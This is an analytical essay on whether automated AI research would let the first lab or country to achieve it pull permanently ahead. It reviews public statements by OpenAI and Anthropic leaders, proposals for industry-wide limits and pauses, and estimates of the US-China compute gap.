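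Their first estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. For the second, they replaced raw compute with the number of experiments at close to the size of the best current models. Because those models kept growing, the cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages even as each unit of compute became cheaper. The second estimate was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

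If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when r is above 1, as in the earlier condition. If σ is below 1, experiments limit research effort however many AI researchers a lab runs. Progress could then accelerate on fixed hardware only if new ideas became easier to find as the field advanced, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu's data cannot show which version is right. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. But Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. If the ratio were wrong by the same factor throughout, the value of σ would not change, but it would if the true ratio shifted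 over the decade. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their second estimate could then be badly wrong. A year later, they and their co-authors on the Cunningham paper described the findings as inconclusive.

Much of the disagreement is about whether small experiments show what will work in large models. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. They also expect abundant AI labour to make each experiment more useful, by catching bugs before it starts and stopping it once the answer is clear. Cunningham and colleagues, however, cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster at large scales than at small ones. If so, a lab might need more chips to make full use of better methods. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on compute mixed and say more data is needed.

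Whether AI labour can replace experiments determines which advantage compounds. If it can, the lab with the best AI gains most from automation. Otherwise, the lab with the most chips gains most, and that lab could be the follower.

### How long each round takes

A lab also has to finish a better model before that model can help build the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time* and shows that if it is fixed, capability can grow extremely fast but cannot become infinite in a finite time, however large each improvement is. Chan and colleagues report that frontier training runs can take three months or more. Labs can shorten the generation time by improving an existing model instead of training one from scratch, but nobody knows the limits of this approach.

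Generation time also affects how much of an advantage a three-month lead gives. If both labs complete a new model every six months, the leader is one model ahead half the time and level the other half. If they complete one every month, the leader is always three models ahead. If each model doubles efficiency, the leader's advantage alternates between nothing and a factor of two in the slow case, and stays at a factor of eight in the fast one.

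## What OpenAI's leaders have said

OpenAI's leaders have warned for years that AI could speed up its own development, and since 2025 they have said that this has begun. None has clearly said in public that the first lab to automate research would pull away from the others. A few remarks come close, so their exact wording and audience matter.

Most of the record comes from three people: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist in 2024.

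### Before ChatGPT, and just after it

Altman wrote about self-improving AI before OpenAI existed. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, posted on his personal blog in early 2015, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought progress might look slow and then suddenly become very fast once software could improve itself, but said it might also be too gradual to notice. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he asked governments to regulate the technology and wrote that what happened with the first superhuman system would be very important. His concern there was whether that system would be safe, rather than how large a lead it would give its owner.

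That December, Altman and Elon Musk launched OpenAI with a plan to share its work openly. An interviewer asked whether this might help a villain. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes Altman's reply that many AIs would probably keep the occasional bad actor in check. He thought this "far more likely" than a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else. Altman came close to denying that one lab would gain overwhelming power, but he was defending a policy of giving discoveries away. OpenAI no longer publishes the methods behind its best models, so one reason for his forecast no longer applies.

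In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, published in February 2023, Altman wrote that AGI "capable enough to accelerate its own progress" could cause major changes surprisingly quickly. Even if the transition started slowly, he expected its final stages to go "pretty quickly". He thought a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe, and said many at OpenAI considered the safest combination of timeline and takeoff speed to be a short timeline with a slow takeoff. One reason was that an early start would leave less of a "compute overhang", a stock of unused chips that could make progress jump once somebody found the right method.

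This is a cautious claim about a speed-up ("it's possible"). Bostrom pointed out that if the final stages go quickly, a lab a few months ahead will have a large capability lead when it completes them. Altman did not draw that conclusion. He called for labs to coordinate and slow down at critical moments, which would matter most if several of them were close in capability.

In a remark to the writer Nate Silver, whose book *On the Edge* came out in 2024, Altman seemed to rule out recursive self-improvement. If Altman meant that, he had changed his mind by 2025.

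### 2025: faster, but smooth

In January 2025, Altman said on psychologist Adam Grant's podcast that a fast takeoff seemed more possible to him than it had a couple of years earlier. When Grant asked how fast, Altman said a small number of years rather than a decade, which is a slow takeoff by the usual definition. Quoting only the first half of his answer makes him sound far more alarmed than he was.

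Around the same time, OpenAI stopped expecting AGI to arrive in one dramatic moment and began to expect steady, incremental improvement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. This doesn't conflict with what Altman told Grant, because progress can be both steady and fast.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (March 2025), the analyst Ben Thompson asked whether a website with a billion daily users or the best AI model would be worth more in five years. Altman chose the website. This may be his most direct comment on whether a lead in models lasts, since anyone who expected the best model to produce an ever-growing lead would have had good reason to choose the model. But the interview was about OpenAI as a consumer company, and ChatGPT was the obvious candidate to become that website.

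In *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 post on his personal blog, Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that existing tools were already helping OpenAI's researchers build better AI. He conceded that this was not the same as an AI rewriting its own code without human help, but called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He made his strongest claim conditionally, writing that if AI makes it possible to do ten years of research in a year, or in a month, the pace of progress "will obviously be quite different".

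Ten years of research in a month is a 120-fold speed-up. If two labs three months apart both sped up that much, the leader would be ahead by thirty years of research at today's pace. Altman did not mention this. The "self-reinforcing loops" he described drive progress as a whole, as when AI earns money that pays for more data centres, or robots build more robots. He attributed the work to "the whole industry, not just OpenAI", and wanted superintelligence to be cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country.

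### The intern and the researcher

In October 2025, Altman and Pachocki said OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman added that the company might completely fail to meet these goals, and that it was announcing them because the public had an interest in knowing them.

OpenAI says it has reached the first goal, the intern. Its September 6 post, *Research acceleration* (2026), defines the intern as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research, including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI had nearly the same definition in March, when Heaven (2026) reported it in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* after interviewing Pachocki for MIT Technology Review.

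However, OpenAI assessed itself, and the data it published only partly support the claim. Success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and those tasks are shorter than the multi-day ones in the definition. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI probably met the target as it had worded it, since an intern can need supervision, but that wording set a fairly low bar.

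The most quoted figure from the post is that OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for each human workday. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), in Fortune, described this as more than three days of research output, but OpenAI had measured only how long the agents ran. OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably not keep up with such figures, because the tasks hardest to automate become the bottleneck. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but the company had far more compute than in 2025, so the record isn't due to its agents alone.

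OpenAI's wording of the second target has changed more than once. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (June 2026) wrote that by March 2028 "we may have a significant fraction of our research being done by AI systems", working together with people. This is a much weaker target than a full automated researcher. If AI did half of the research instantly, the other half would still limit the total speed-up to a factor of two (Amdahl's law). By September, OpenAI had returned to the stronger version, reporting "strong progress toward creating an automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Whether OpenAI has met its target by then may depend on which version is used.

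The June essay also contains the company's firmest claim about speed. Altman and Pachocki wrote that within a few years, the speed of the whole field's progress will depend above all on AI that does AI research. They also argued that a future with widely distributed power is safer, and that an international organisation should be able to slow frontier development when necessary.

The chief scientists of OpenAI and other labs were among those who signed a 2026 joint statement, which Anthropic co-founder Clark reprinted. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, but that it was hard to predict exactly how much this would accelerate progress.

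### "The only way to remain at the frontier"

On the day OpenAI announced that it had its intern, Pachocki (2026) published a personal essay, *An Alien Mind*, on the company's website. He wrote that OpenAI focuses its research on recursive self-improvement because "we believe it is the only way to remain at the frontier". No other sentence in OpenAI's public record connects automated research with competition as directly.

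Pachocki's claim, like the reasoning Mowshowitz found in Anthropic's registration statement, is that a lab that does not automate its research drops out of the leading group. He did not say that the first lab to automate would stay ahead of the second.

Pachocki's account of where progress comes from suggests a different advantage, having more compute. He wrote that "meaningful algorithmic progress tends to correlate with access to compute", and called automated research a more dramatic form of turning compute into intelligence. If he is right, the lab with the most chips will gain the most from automation. He also said that OpenAI guarded against leakage when it released its first reasoning model, by hiding the model's chain of thought, the written-out steps by which it reaches an answer. OpenAI did this mainly so that it could keep using those steps to monitor the model, and secondarily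 to prevent distillation.

Pachocki had a "strong expectation" that the present speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. But he did not think the field should greatly accelerate research, and he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. Kahn found the argument circular, since Pachocki also wrote that the best reason to keep training much smarter models quickly was to defend against other AI. The two positions are compatible if every lab slows down together, but a lab that believes it must automate to stay at the frontier will find it hard to slow down alone.

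The essay comes closest to the claim about wider power when Pachocki warns of "extreme concentration of power". He fears that a few people with a large computer could do what once took thousands of experts. Those people could belong to any of several equally advanced labs, or to a government, so the danger he describes does not depend on one lab's lead.

### One company that stops all the others

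Altman explicitly discussed a decisive lead at a staff meeting in October 2026. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that he described three proposals the industry had considered for developing AI safely. According to Huxiu's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026), a Chinese account of that report, the first was an international regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and the second was a merger of the main labs. In the third, one company gets so far ahead that it can use its economic and technical advantage to stop everyone else from continuing. The Information's headline describes this company as melting its rivals' GPUs, the chips that AI runs on.

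The third proposal combines a permanent lead with power beyond the industry, which would give its owner something very like Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. Altman favoured the regulator and opposed the single company. Opposing that outcome in front of his staff suggests that he considered it possible, but in these accounts he did not say that it was likely or that automated research would cause it. The accounts are also thirdhand in places, because Huxiu retold a story that The Information got from two people who knew what was said.

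Huxiu also reported him as saying that OpenAI could not give up its competitive position while it waited for others to agree. This could mean that he thinks OpenAI could never regain a lost position, or only that it would lose customers and staff if it fell behind.

In public, he has described concentrated power as a danger. TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* quoted him in November as saying that AI could go badly wrong if people lose control of it or if "one person or company or country gets way too powerful".

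### The proposal for limits

*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that on November 23, 2026, Pachocki proposed limits on AI development for the whole industry. A week later, Altman and Brockman made this a company position in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Downes (2026), under the same title, quotes its two principles, that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that labs should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold.

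They suggest measuring capability by *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns probability pᵢ to the piece of text that actually comes next, then over N pieces:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ)

According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They did not specify where to set it, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Downes called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

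Constantin reports that Altman and Brockman want shared limits so that cautious labs are not left behind, and that they described OpenAI's own pause in September as having come "at a real competitive cost". A lab that stops for two weeks loses two weeks whether or not leads compound, so the remark is no evidence that Altman and Brockman think early leads grow.

If labs kept to such limits, they would partly undo a lead. A leader that reached a threshold three months before its rival but could not yet show adequate safeguards would have to wait, and the rival could catch up in capability. However, the leader could use its chips for other models while it waited, and might advance quickly once it was allowed to continue. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, the computing capacity devoted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week, but OpenAI found that other models took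 up about 85% of the freed capacity. A common limit would still help the labs that are behind more than it would help the leader.

### The record, sorted by claim

| Date | Speaker and setting | Claim about leads or speed | Firmness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2015 | Altman, personal blog | Speed-up | "may" |
| December 2015 | Altman, at OpenAI's launch | Doubts that one AI will dominate | "far more likely" |
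| February 2023 | Altman, company website | Speed-up | "It's possible" |
| June 2025 | Altman, personal blog | Speed-up | Firm about a small one, "if" for a huge one |
| June 2026 | Altman and Pachocki, company website | Speed-up | "will", within a few years |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, research post | Speed-up | Based on usage data, with a warning about bottlenecks |
| September 2026 | Pachocki, company website | Speed-up; a lab that does not automate falls behind | "we believe" |
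| October 2026 | Altman, staff meeting | Permanent lead and wider power, as a scenario he opposes | Known only from press reports |
| November 2026 | Altman and Brockman, company website | Slowing down alone costs ground | Firm |

No row in the table contains the full second claim, that automated research will increase the first lab's lead over its rivals. Its absence is weak evidence about what OpenAI's leaders believe. Since 2015 they have publicly argued for spreading power widely, and they now want competitors and governments to agree to slow down. Saying publicly that whoever automates research first will win would undermine both positions and give rivals a reason to hurry. They might tell investors something different in private.

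## What Anthropic's leaders have said about competing labs

Amodei has made stronger public claims than OpenAI's leaders. He has said that the advantage from better coding AI is already growing, but that no single company will end up with the whole industry.

### The podium exchange

In the February 2026 interview in which Amodei estimated Anthropic's speed-up, Patel questioned whether coding tools help at all. He cited a study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI but were about 20% less productive. Amodei replied that the gain inside Anthropic was "really unambiguous". He added that Anthropic would not bother to keep competitors away from its tools if those tools were secretly slowing its own work.

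Patel then asked why the lab with the best coding model did not pull away, and why OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind were instead "just shifting around the podium every few months".

Amodei answered that the speed-up had been too small to matter until recently. Now that it had grown from about 5% to 15–20%, it was "one of several factors that kind of matters". He compared the process to a snowball and gave figures for its growth (10%, 20%, 25%, 40%) without dates. He also called it a "soft takeoff", with smooth but fairly steep exponentials. Because of Amdahl's law, Anthropic would have to keep removing whatever still stopped AI from doing the whole job. For example, even if AI does its share of the work instantly, that share must be at least 29% to produce a 40% speed-up.

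The 15–20% figure compares Anthropic with a hypothetical Anthropic that has no coding models, but Patel had asked about rivals, which have coding models too. If AI makes Anthropic 20% faster and a rival 15% faster, Anthropic gains only about two weeks on the rival each year. At 40% and 25%, it gains about six weeks.

An effect of two weeks a year would be too small to detect in rankings that change with every release. Amodei was therefore right that the changes in ranking among the top labs were consistent with a self-reinforcing lead, but they were equally consistent with there being no such effect. The exchange is good evidence that he believes in the effect, but it provides very little evidence that he is right.

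Amodei's estimate of the speed-up itself seems reasonable. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside assessment from spring 2026, put the speed-up in research engineering at about 1.4 times at the start of the year, rising to about 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic. If engineering made up half of all research work, a 1.4-fold speed-up would make research as a whole 17% faster, in the middle of his range.

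### Three or four companies

Later in the interview, Patel asked why Anthropic was not buying far more compute. Amodei expected that a "country of geniuses in a data center", his term for millions of copies of an AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, would probably exist within a few years. Those copies could do AI research. Amodei asked whether a trillion dollars of compute a year would achieve much more than $300 billion. Patel said it would if a competitor was buying a trillion. Amodei conceded "some gain", but said that a company that spent that much and misjudged its growth by a year would go bankrupt.

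This caution is hard to reconcile with a belief that a small lead will soon decide the race. Someone who believed that would have reason to accept a higher risk of bankruptcy, although investors might not let them. Anthropic's spending plans are more consistent with a belief that the leader's advantage will grow slowly.

Amodei then said that he did not expect a monopoly. He compared AI to cloud computing, which has "three, maybe four" large providers because entering the business takes enormous capital and rare skills. Monopolies such as Facebook's, he said, usually come from network effects, where each new user makes the product more valuable to the others. He also expected AI models to stay more distinct from one another than cloud services are. (He joked that his lawyers never want him to say "monopoly", so he may have had a legal reason to predict an oligopoly.)

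High entry costs explain why there would be few companies, but not why they would stay level. The snowball he had described earlier could separate them even without network effects. Differences between models might keep customers divided while the labs are close, but probably not if one lab's model became much better at everything. Together, his remarks suggest that a small group pulls away from everyone else while the gaps within it widen slowly. The plural "companies" in Anthropic's 2023 pitch deck also fits this reading.

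Amodei also raised the possibility that, if AI models can produce AI models, that ability might spread through the whole economy until no company has a lasting advantage in anything. He placed this long after the arrival of the "country of geniuses". Patel suggested that it might come sooner, since few technologies spread as quickly as new AI algorithms. Amodei replied that coding was advancing fast but other parts of AI research were not. His reply addressed how quickly AI improves at different kinds of work, but not whether a lab can keep its methods from its rivals.

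### When AI might build its successor

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published a few weeks before the interview, Amodei wrote that AI was already "substantially accelerating" Anthropic's progress. He thought this feedback loop "may be only 1–2 years away" from the point where one generation of AI builds the next autonomously. That would be between early 2027 and early 2028, though he gave this only as a possibility.

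The essay also contains his firmest warning about a self-reinforcing lead, but that warning concerns an authoritarian country getting to the loop first. He wrote almost the opposite about companies, saying that if one of them does not build powerful AI, others will do so "nearly as fast". He included AI companies among those that might use AI to seize power, but ranked them below China's government, democracies with advanced AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. In his view, the main things companies lack compared with a state are legitimacy and infrastructure. His warning about companies applies to any company with frontier models, whether or not it is ahead.

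Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, heads the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute. In issue 455 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, published in May 2026, he estimated at least a 60% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028. He gave a 30% chance for 2027 and did not expect it to happen in 2026.

Clark argues that AI can already do most, and perhaps all, of the *engineering* in AI development. On SWE-Bench, a test of real software problems, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. He is less sure about *research*, but thinks it rarely needs brilliant ideas and that most progress comes from making a system bigger, finding out what breaks and fixing it. On PostTrainBench, which tests whether AI agents can improve small models through further training, the best agents scored 25–28%, compared with 51% for the versions made by human researchers.

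He gave later dates more weight because he thought research needs some creativity, which AI had not yet shown in a transformative way. He wrote that if the forecast fails, the failure will probably reveal a fundamental deficiency in current methods.

It is less clear what would count as a success. In the newsletter, Clark described both an AI that "could plausibly" build its own successor and a frontier model able to train one. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he described telling an AI to make a better version of itself and having it do so entirely alone. A model might train a successor that is no better than itself, or that costs more than one built by people. Clark also expected a demonstration with a smaller, non-frontier model within a year or two. That would not fulfil the main forecast, although some journalists would surely report that it did.

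Clark based his forecast mainly on public information and listed OpenAI and several start-ups among those working towards the same goal. He did not predict which lab would be ahead. If everything needed to reach the goal is public, several labs could reach it at about the same time. Being first would then matter only if progress afterwards were so fast that a few months made a large difference.

### Three futures

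A month later, Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro set out three possible futures in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

In one scenario, the trend stalls, either because more compute and data do not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, or because the world runs short of chips or electricity. Favaro and Clark included this scenario "for completeness" but did not think it likely, because no capability they could measure had yet begun to level off.

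In another scenario, efficiency gains compound while people continue to choose research directions and judge results. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Favaro and Clark thought AI development was probably heading this way. They expected bottlenecks to limit the overall pace, and Anthropic had already run into some. AI was producing code faster than people could review it, and staff had more ideas than they could pursue.

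In the last scenario, which Favaro and Clark called plausible, AI systems take over AI research completely and build their own successors. People would mostly oversee the work, and the pace of progress would depend on compute and on how quickly the AI found more efficient methods. Favaro and Clark were least certain about whether such systems would remain aligned, meaning that they would still do what people intend.

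Clark had just given full automation a better than even chance by the end of 2028, but he now described human-directed gains as the likely future. The two views are consistent if the human-directed period comes first and is short. A company paper with two authors may also be worded more cautiously than a personal newsletter.

Favaro and Clark did not discuss which lab would win in each future, but their descriptions have implications for that question. If people still direct the research, labs with similar AI could differ in how well they find and remove bottlenecks, which Favaro and Clark suggested might become an organisation's most important skill. That skill would be harder to copy than an algorithm, so a lead based on it might last. Under full self-improvement, much would depend on compute, so the lab with the most chips could overtake the lab with the best model.

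### The argument against pausing alone

Favaro and Clark thought it would probably be good to slow AI development if that were possible. One reason is that small errors can add up when AI systems train their successors. In his newsletter, Clark gave the example of an alignment technique that is 99.9% accurate in each generation. It would be about 95% accurate after 50 generations and about 61% accurate after 500.

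But they did not think Anthropic should stop alone, because "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". They expected Anthropic would slow down or pause if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. That would require several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides.

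Whether a rival inherits the lead depends partly on how long the leader pauses. Suppose a lab is three months ahead and stops for six months while its rival continues at the same pace. The rival will then be three months ahead. If the leader stops for only two months, it will still be a month ahead when it resumes. Favaro and Clark wrote that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is", but this is true only if the pause lasts longer than the lead.

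The lost position matters more if leads compound, because the lab that paused might then never catch up. Otherwise it can catch up later, as followers have often done. The argument therefore depends heavily on the belief that leads are self-reinforcing, and the evidence for this in the podium exchange was thin.

A change of leader would also make the world less safe only if the new leader were less careful than the old one. Favaro and Clark did specify that the danger lies in letting the "least cautious actors" catch up, but every lab can think of itself as the careful one, in which case none will stop first. The case for Anthropic staying in front also needs an argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei tends to assert this rather than argue for it.

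A pause by the leader might also slow its rivals, since they would have less to copy and less pressure to keep up. Amodei (2026) acknowledged in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If so, a pause by the leader alone would achieve somewhat more than Favaro and Clark allowed.

Their insistence on verification is better founded. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a lab that cheats can make progress until someone notices. If that takes two months, its algorithmic efficiency improves by about 35% at today's estimated sixfold yearly rate, or nearly triples at a hypothetical 600-fold rate. Inspectors would therefore have to detect cheating faster as AI research sped up.

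Labs would also need a common measure of what they had agreed to limit, and Pachocki's proposal to use perplexity shows how hard that is to find. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per piece, so comparing the two directly is misleading. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures on Anthropic's behalf but objected that perplexity misses what models learn in reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches them to solve problems and write code. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese account of the article, Kaplan's example was that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scores better than its o3 model on perplexity but worse on Anthropic's internal index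 of overall capability (137 against 149). A perplexity limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, before o3.

### Critics, and what Anthropic did next

In the Scientific American article *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not consider Anthropic's paper a genuine call to slow down. He said there was "zero chance" of a slowdown because Elon Musk, for one, would never agree. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, said the big AI companies were all jumping on a "hype train".

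Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, noted that Anthropic had dropped a related promise in February. It had promised not to start training a model until it was sure that its safeguards would be good enough. Kaplan said at the time that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic stopped while competitors pressed ahead. Anthropic used the same reasoning in the June paper, but it had given up a unilateral commitment and was now offering one that depended on its rivals.

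Donald Trump's adviser David Sacks had earlier accused Anthropic of using safety regulation to slow its rivals, which the company denies. In September, Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company asking everyone to slow down was the one in the lead. A leader does benefit from keeping the ranking fixed. But a leader that believed its advantage was compounding would give up more than anyone else by agreeing to a freeze, so a selfish motive makes most sense if Anthropic thinks its lead is fragile.

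Anthropic's position has moved since June. In January, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace" at which AI models become more capable, partly because progress had been so fast since the summer. Karpf reported that Altman and Musk responded favourably. Their response makes Giansiracusa's "zero chance" look too strong, although it is much easier for them to praise the plan than to follow it.

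In November, Amodei still considered a full pause infeasible and undesirable, but Anthropic began to slow down without waiting for its rivals. According to the Chinese technology outlet InfoQ, it delayed training its latest model by at least six weeks. It also began a trial of a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that period, Anthropic will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days at first.

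The waiting period barely delays Anthropic if each new model speeds up research just slightly. Suppose a new model would raise the total speed-up from 20% to 25%, two figures from Amodei's description of the snowball. Using the older model for another 14 days would then set Anthropic back by about half a day. The six-week delay is a much larger setback, and by the June paper's reasoning it could be enough to change which lab is ahead.

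## Anthropic's argument that the United States could lock in a lead over China

Anthropic makes its strongest case for a self-reinforcing lead when it compares countries rather than companies. It argues that the United States has far more AI chips than China, that more chips lead to better methods, and that AI that helps build its own successors can then turn a lead of months into a lasting one. Anthropic uses this argument to defend export controls.

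Two texts set out the argument. Amodei published *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released models that came close to American ones at a lower cost. In May 2026, Anthropic published a policy paper, *2028*, which describes one future in which the United States is well ahead of China and another in which the two are level.

### How the claim became firmer

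Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that building it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He said several American companies would "definitely" have the chips. He argued that China could not make good enough chips any time soon and would have to get them from abroad, which only well-enforced export controls could prevent.

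If China got the chips anyway, Amodei feared that it would put more of its AI to military use and could take the lead "for everything". If China did not get them, he said, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. He said it was unclear whether that would last, but because AI can eventually help make smarter AI, there was "at least the possibility" that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

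In May 2026, Anthropic spelled out the steps in between:

1. The United States and its allies have much more compute than China.
2. More compute lets their labs run more experiments.
3. More experiments produce more algorithmic improvements, which make every chip more useful.
4. AI models do more and more of this research and help build their successors.
5. The advantage in compute therefore becomes a durable lead in AI.

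| Premise | Amodei, January 2025 | Anthropic, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China is short of chips | If governments enforce the controls well | Already true, and the gap "appears to be widening" |
| AI helps build better AI | "eventually" | "increasingly" |
| The lead lasts | "at least the possibility" | Compute advantage "compounds" into a durable lead |
| Length of the lead | Not given | 12–24 months by 2028, if policy changes |

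Amodei had been unsure whether the mechanism would work at all, but Anthropic stated it as a fact. Anthropic was unsure only about policy, writing that "it may be possible to lock in" the lead if America and its allies act soon. AI was doing much more research by then, which justifies stating the fourth step more firmly. In September 2026, Amodei went further and wrote that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry. But that doesn't justify dropping the doubt about the fifth step, because an industry-wide speed-up would not necessarily favour one country.

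In Anthropic's favourable scenario, the United States has a time lead of 12–24 months. China gets in 2029 or 2030 what American labs release in 2028, and the lead is still growing. Anthropic claims just as firmly that a lead in AI "will enable a widening lead across the full national security technology stack".

Anthropic does not claim that the lead would be permanent. It warns that "race" can falsely suggest a finish line, after which one side has won for good, and instead expects "an ongoing contest for advantage". This is in tension with "lock in", because a country that has to keep defending its lead has not locked it in. Amodei's remarks to Patel in February 2026 suggest a way to reconcile the two. He said that "the other side is always catching up", and that he wanted democracies to have the stronger bargaining position when countries set the rules for powerful AI. On this reading,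 the lead only has to last until countries negotiate those rules.

A lead can also grow without being self-reinforcing. In September, Amodei proposed that Washington stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes his prediction that such measures would slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". That lead would grow because Washington was holding China back, so it might shrink if Washington stopped.

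Anthropic explicitly calls only one cycle self-reinforcing, and it is mostly diplomatic. In this cycle, a large lead makes the United States a more attractive partner, more partners mean a bigger market for American AI, and the best researchers move to wherever the most advanced AI is being developed. This could happen even if AI never did any research.

### How large the compute gap is

Anthropic cites an analysis of the plans of Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, and Huawei, its main Chinese counterpart. The analysis projects that Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts the gap at roughly 25-fold, or 4%.

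One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need beside their processors. Epoch AI expects Chinese factories to make much more of it, cutting Nvidia's advantage in usable memory from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But by then Nvidia should get nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

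Comparing the two companies leaves out some of each country's compute. Google and Amazon also make AI chips, and China has chips that it bought, smuggled or rented from abroad. Anthropic's figure for the countries comes from another study, which estimates that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if America tightened its restrictions. People who describe the elevenfold advantage as current leave out that condition.

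Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to count the cooling units at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia and estimate how much power its computers could use. They then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimate that Horinger has as much computing capacity as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. This is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Of the other Chinese sites they reviewed, only two probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, which is still far below Colossus 2's current capacity.

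Horinger does not cover the many chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Russian site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reported in October 2026 that China would have remote access to the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is nearly equal to the computing power of Colossus 2, and the 2027 figure would give China the "millions of chips" that Amodei wanted to keep from it.

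Amodei's 2025 essay did not anticipate that Chinese companies could avoid smuggling by renting chips in Southeast Asia. He argued that smugglers might hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion. American prosecutors have since charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. In May 2026, Anthropic complained that American export law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them, and asked Congress and the administration to close the gap. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported in November that Washington and the American labs were moving against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation at the same time.

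The gap also depends on America's chip exports to China. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could produce for itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

China's advantage is electricity. Yew and Wen (2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*) think the huge number of power plants China is building could help narrow the gap, and Anthropic also lists cheap energy among China's strengths. Plentiful power makes it easier to run Huawei's less efficient chips, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips.

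The first premise is therefore sound for chips made in China but much less certain for the chips that Chinese labs can use. If the November measures fail, the gap in chips available for research could be far smaller than elevenfold.

### Whether more compute leads to better methods

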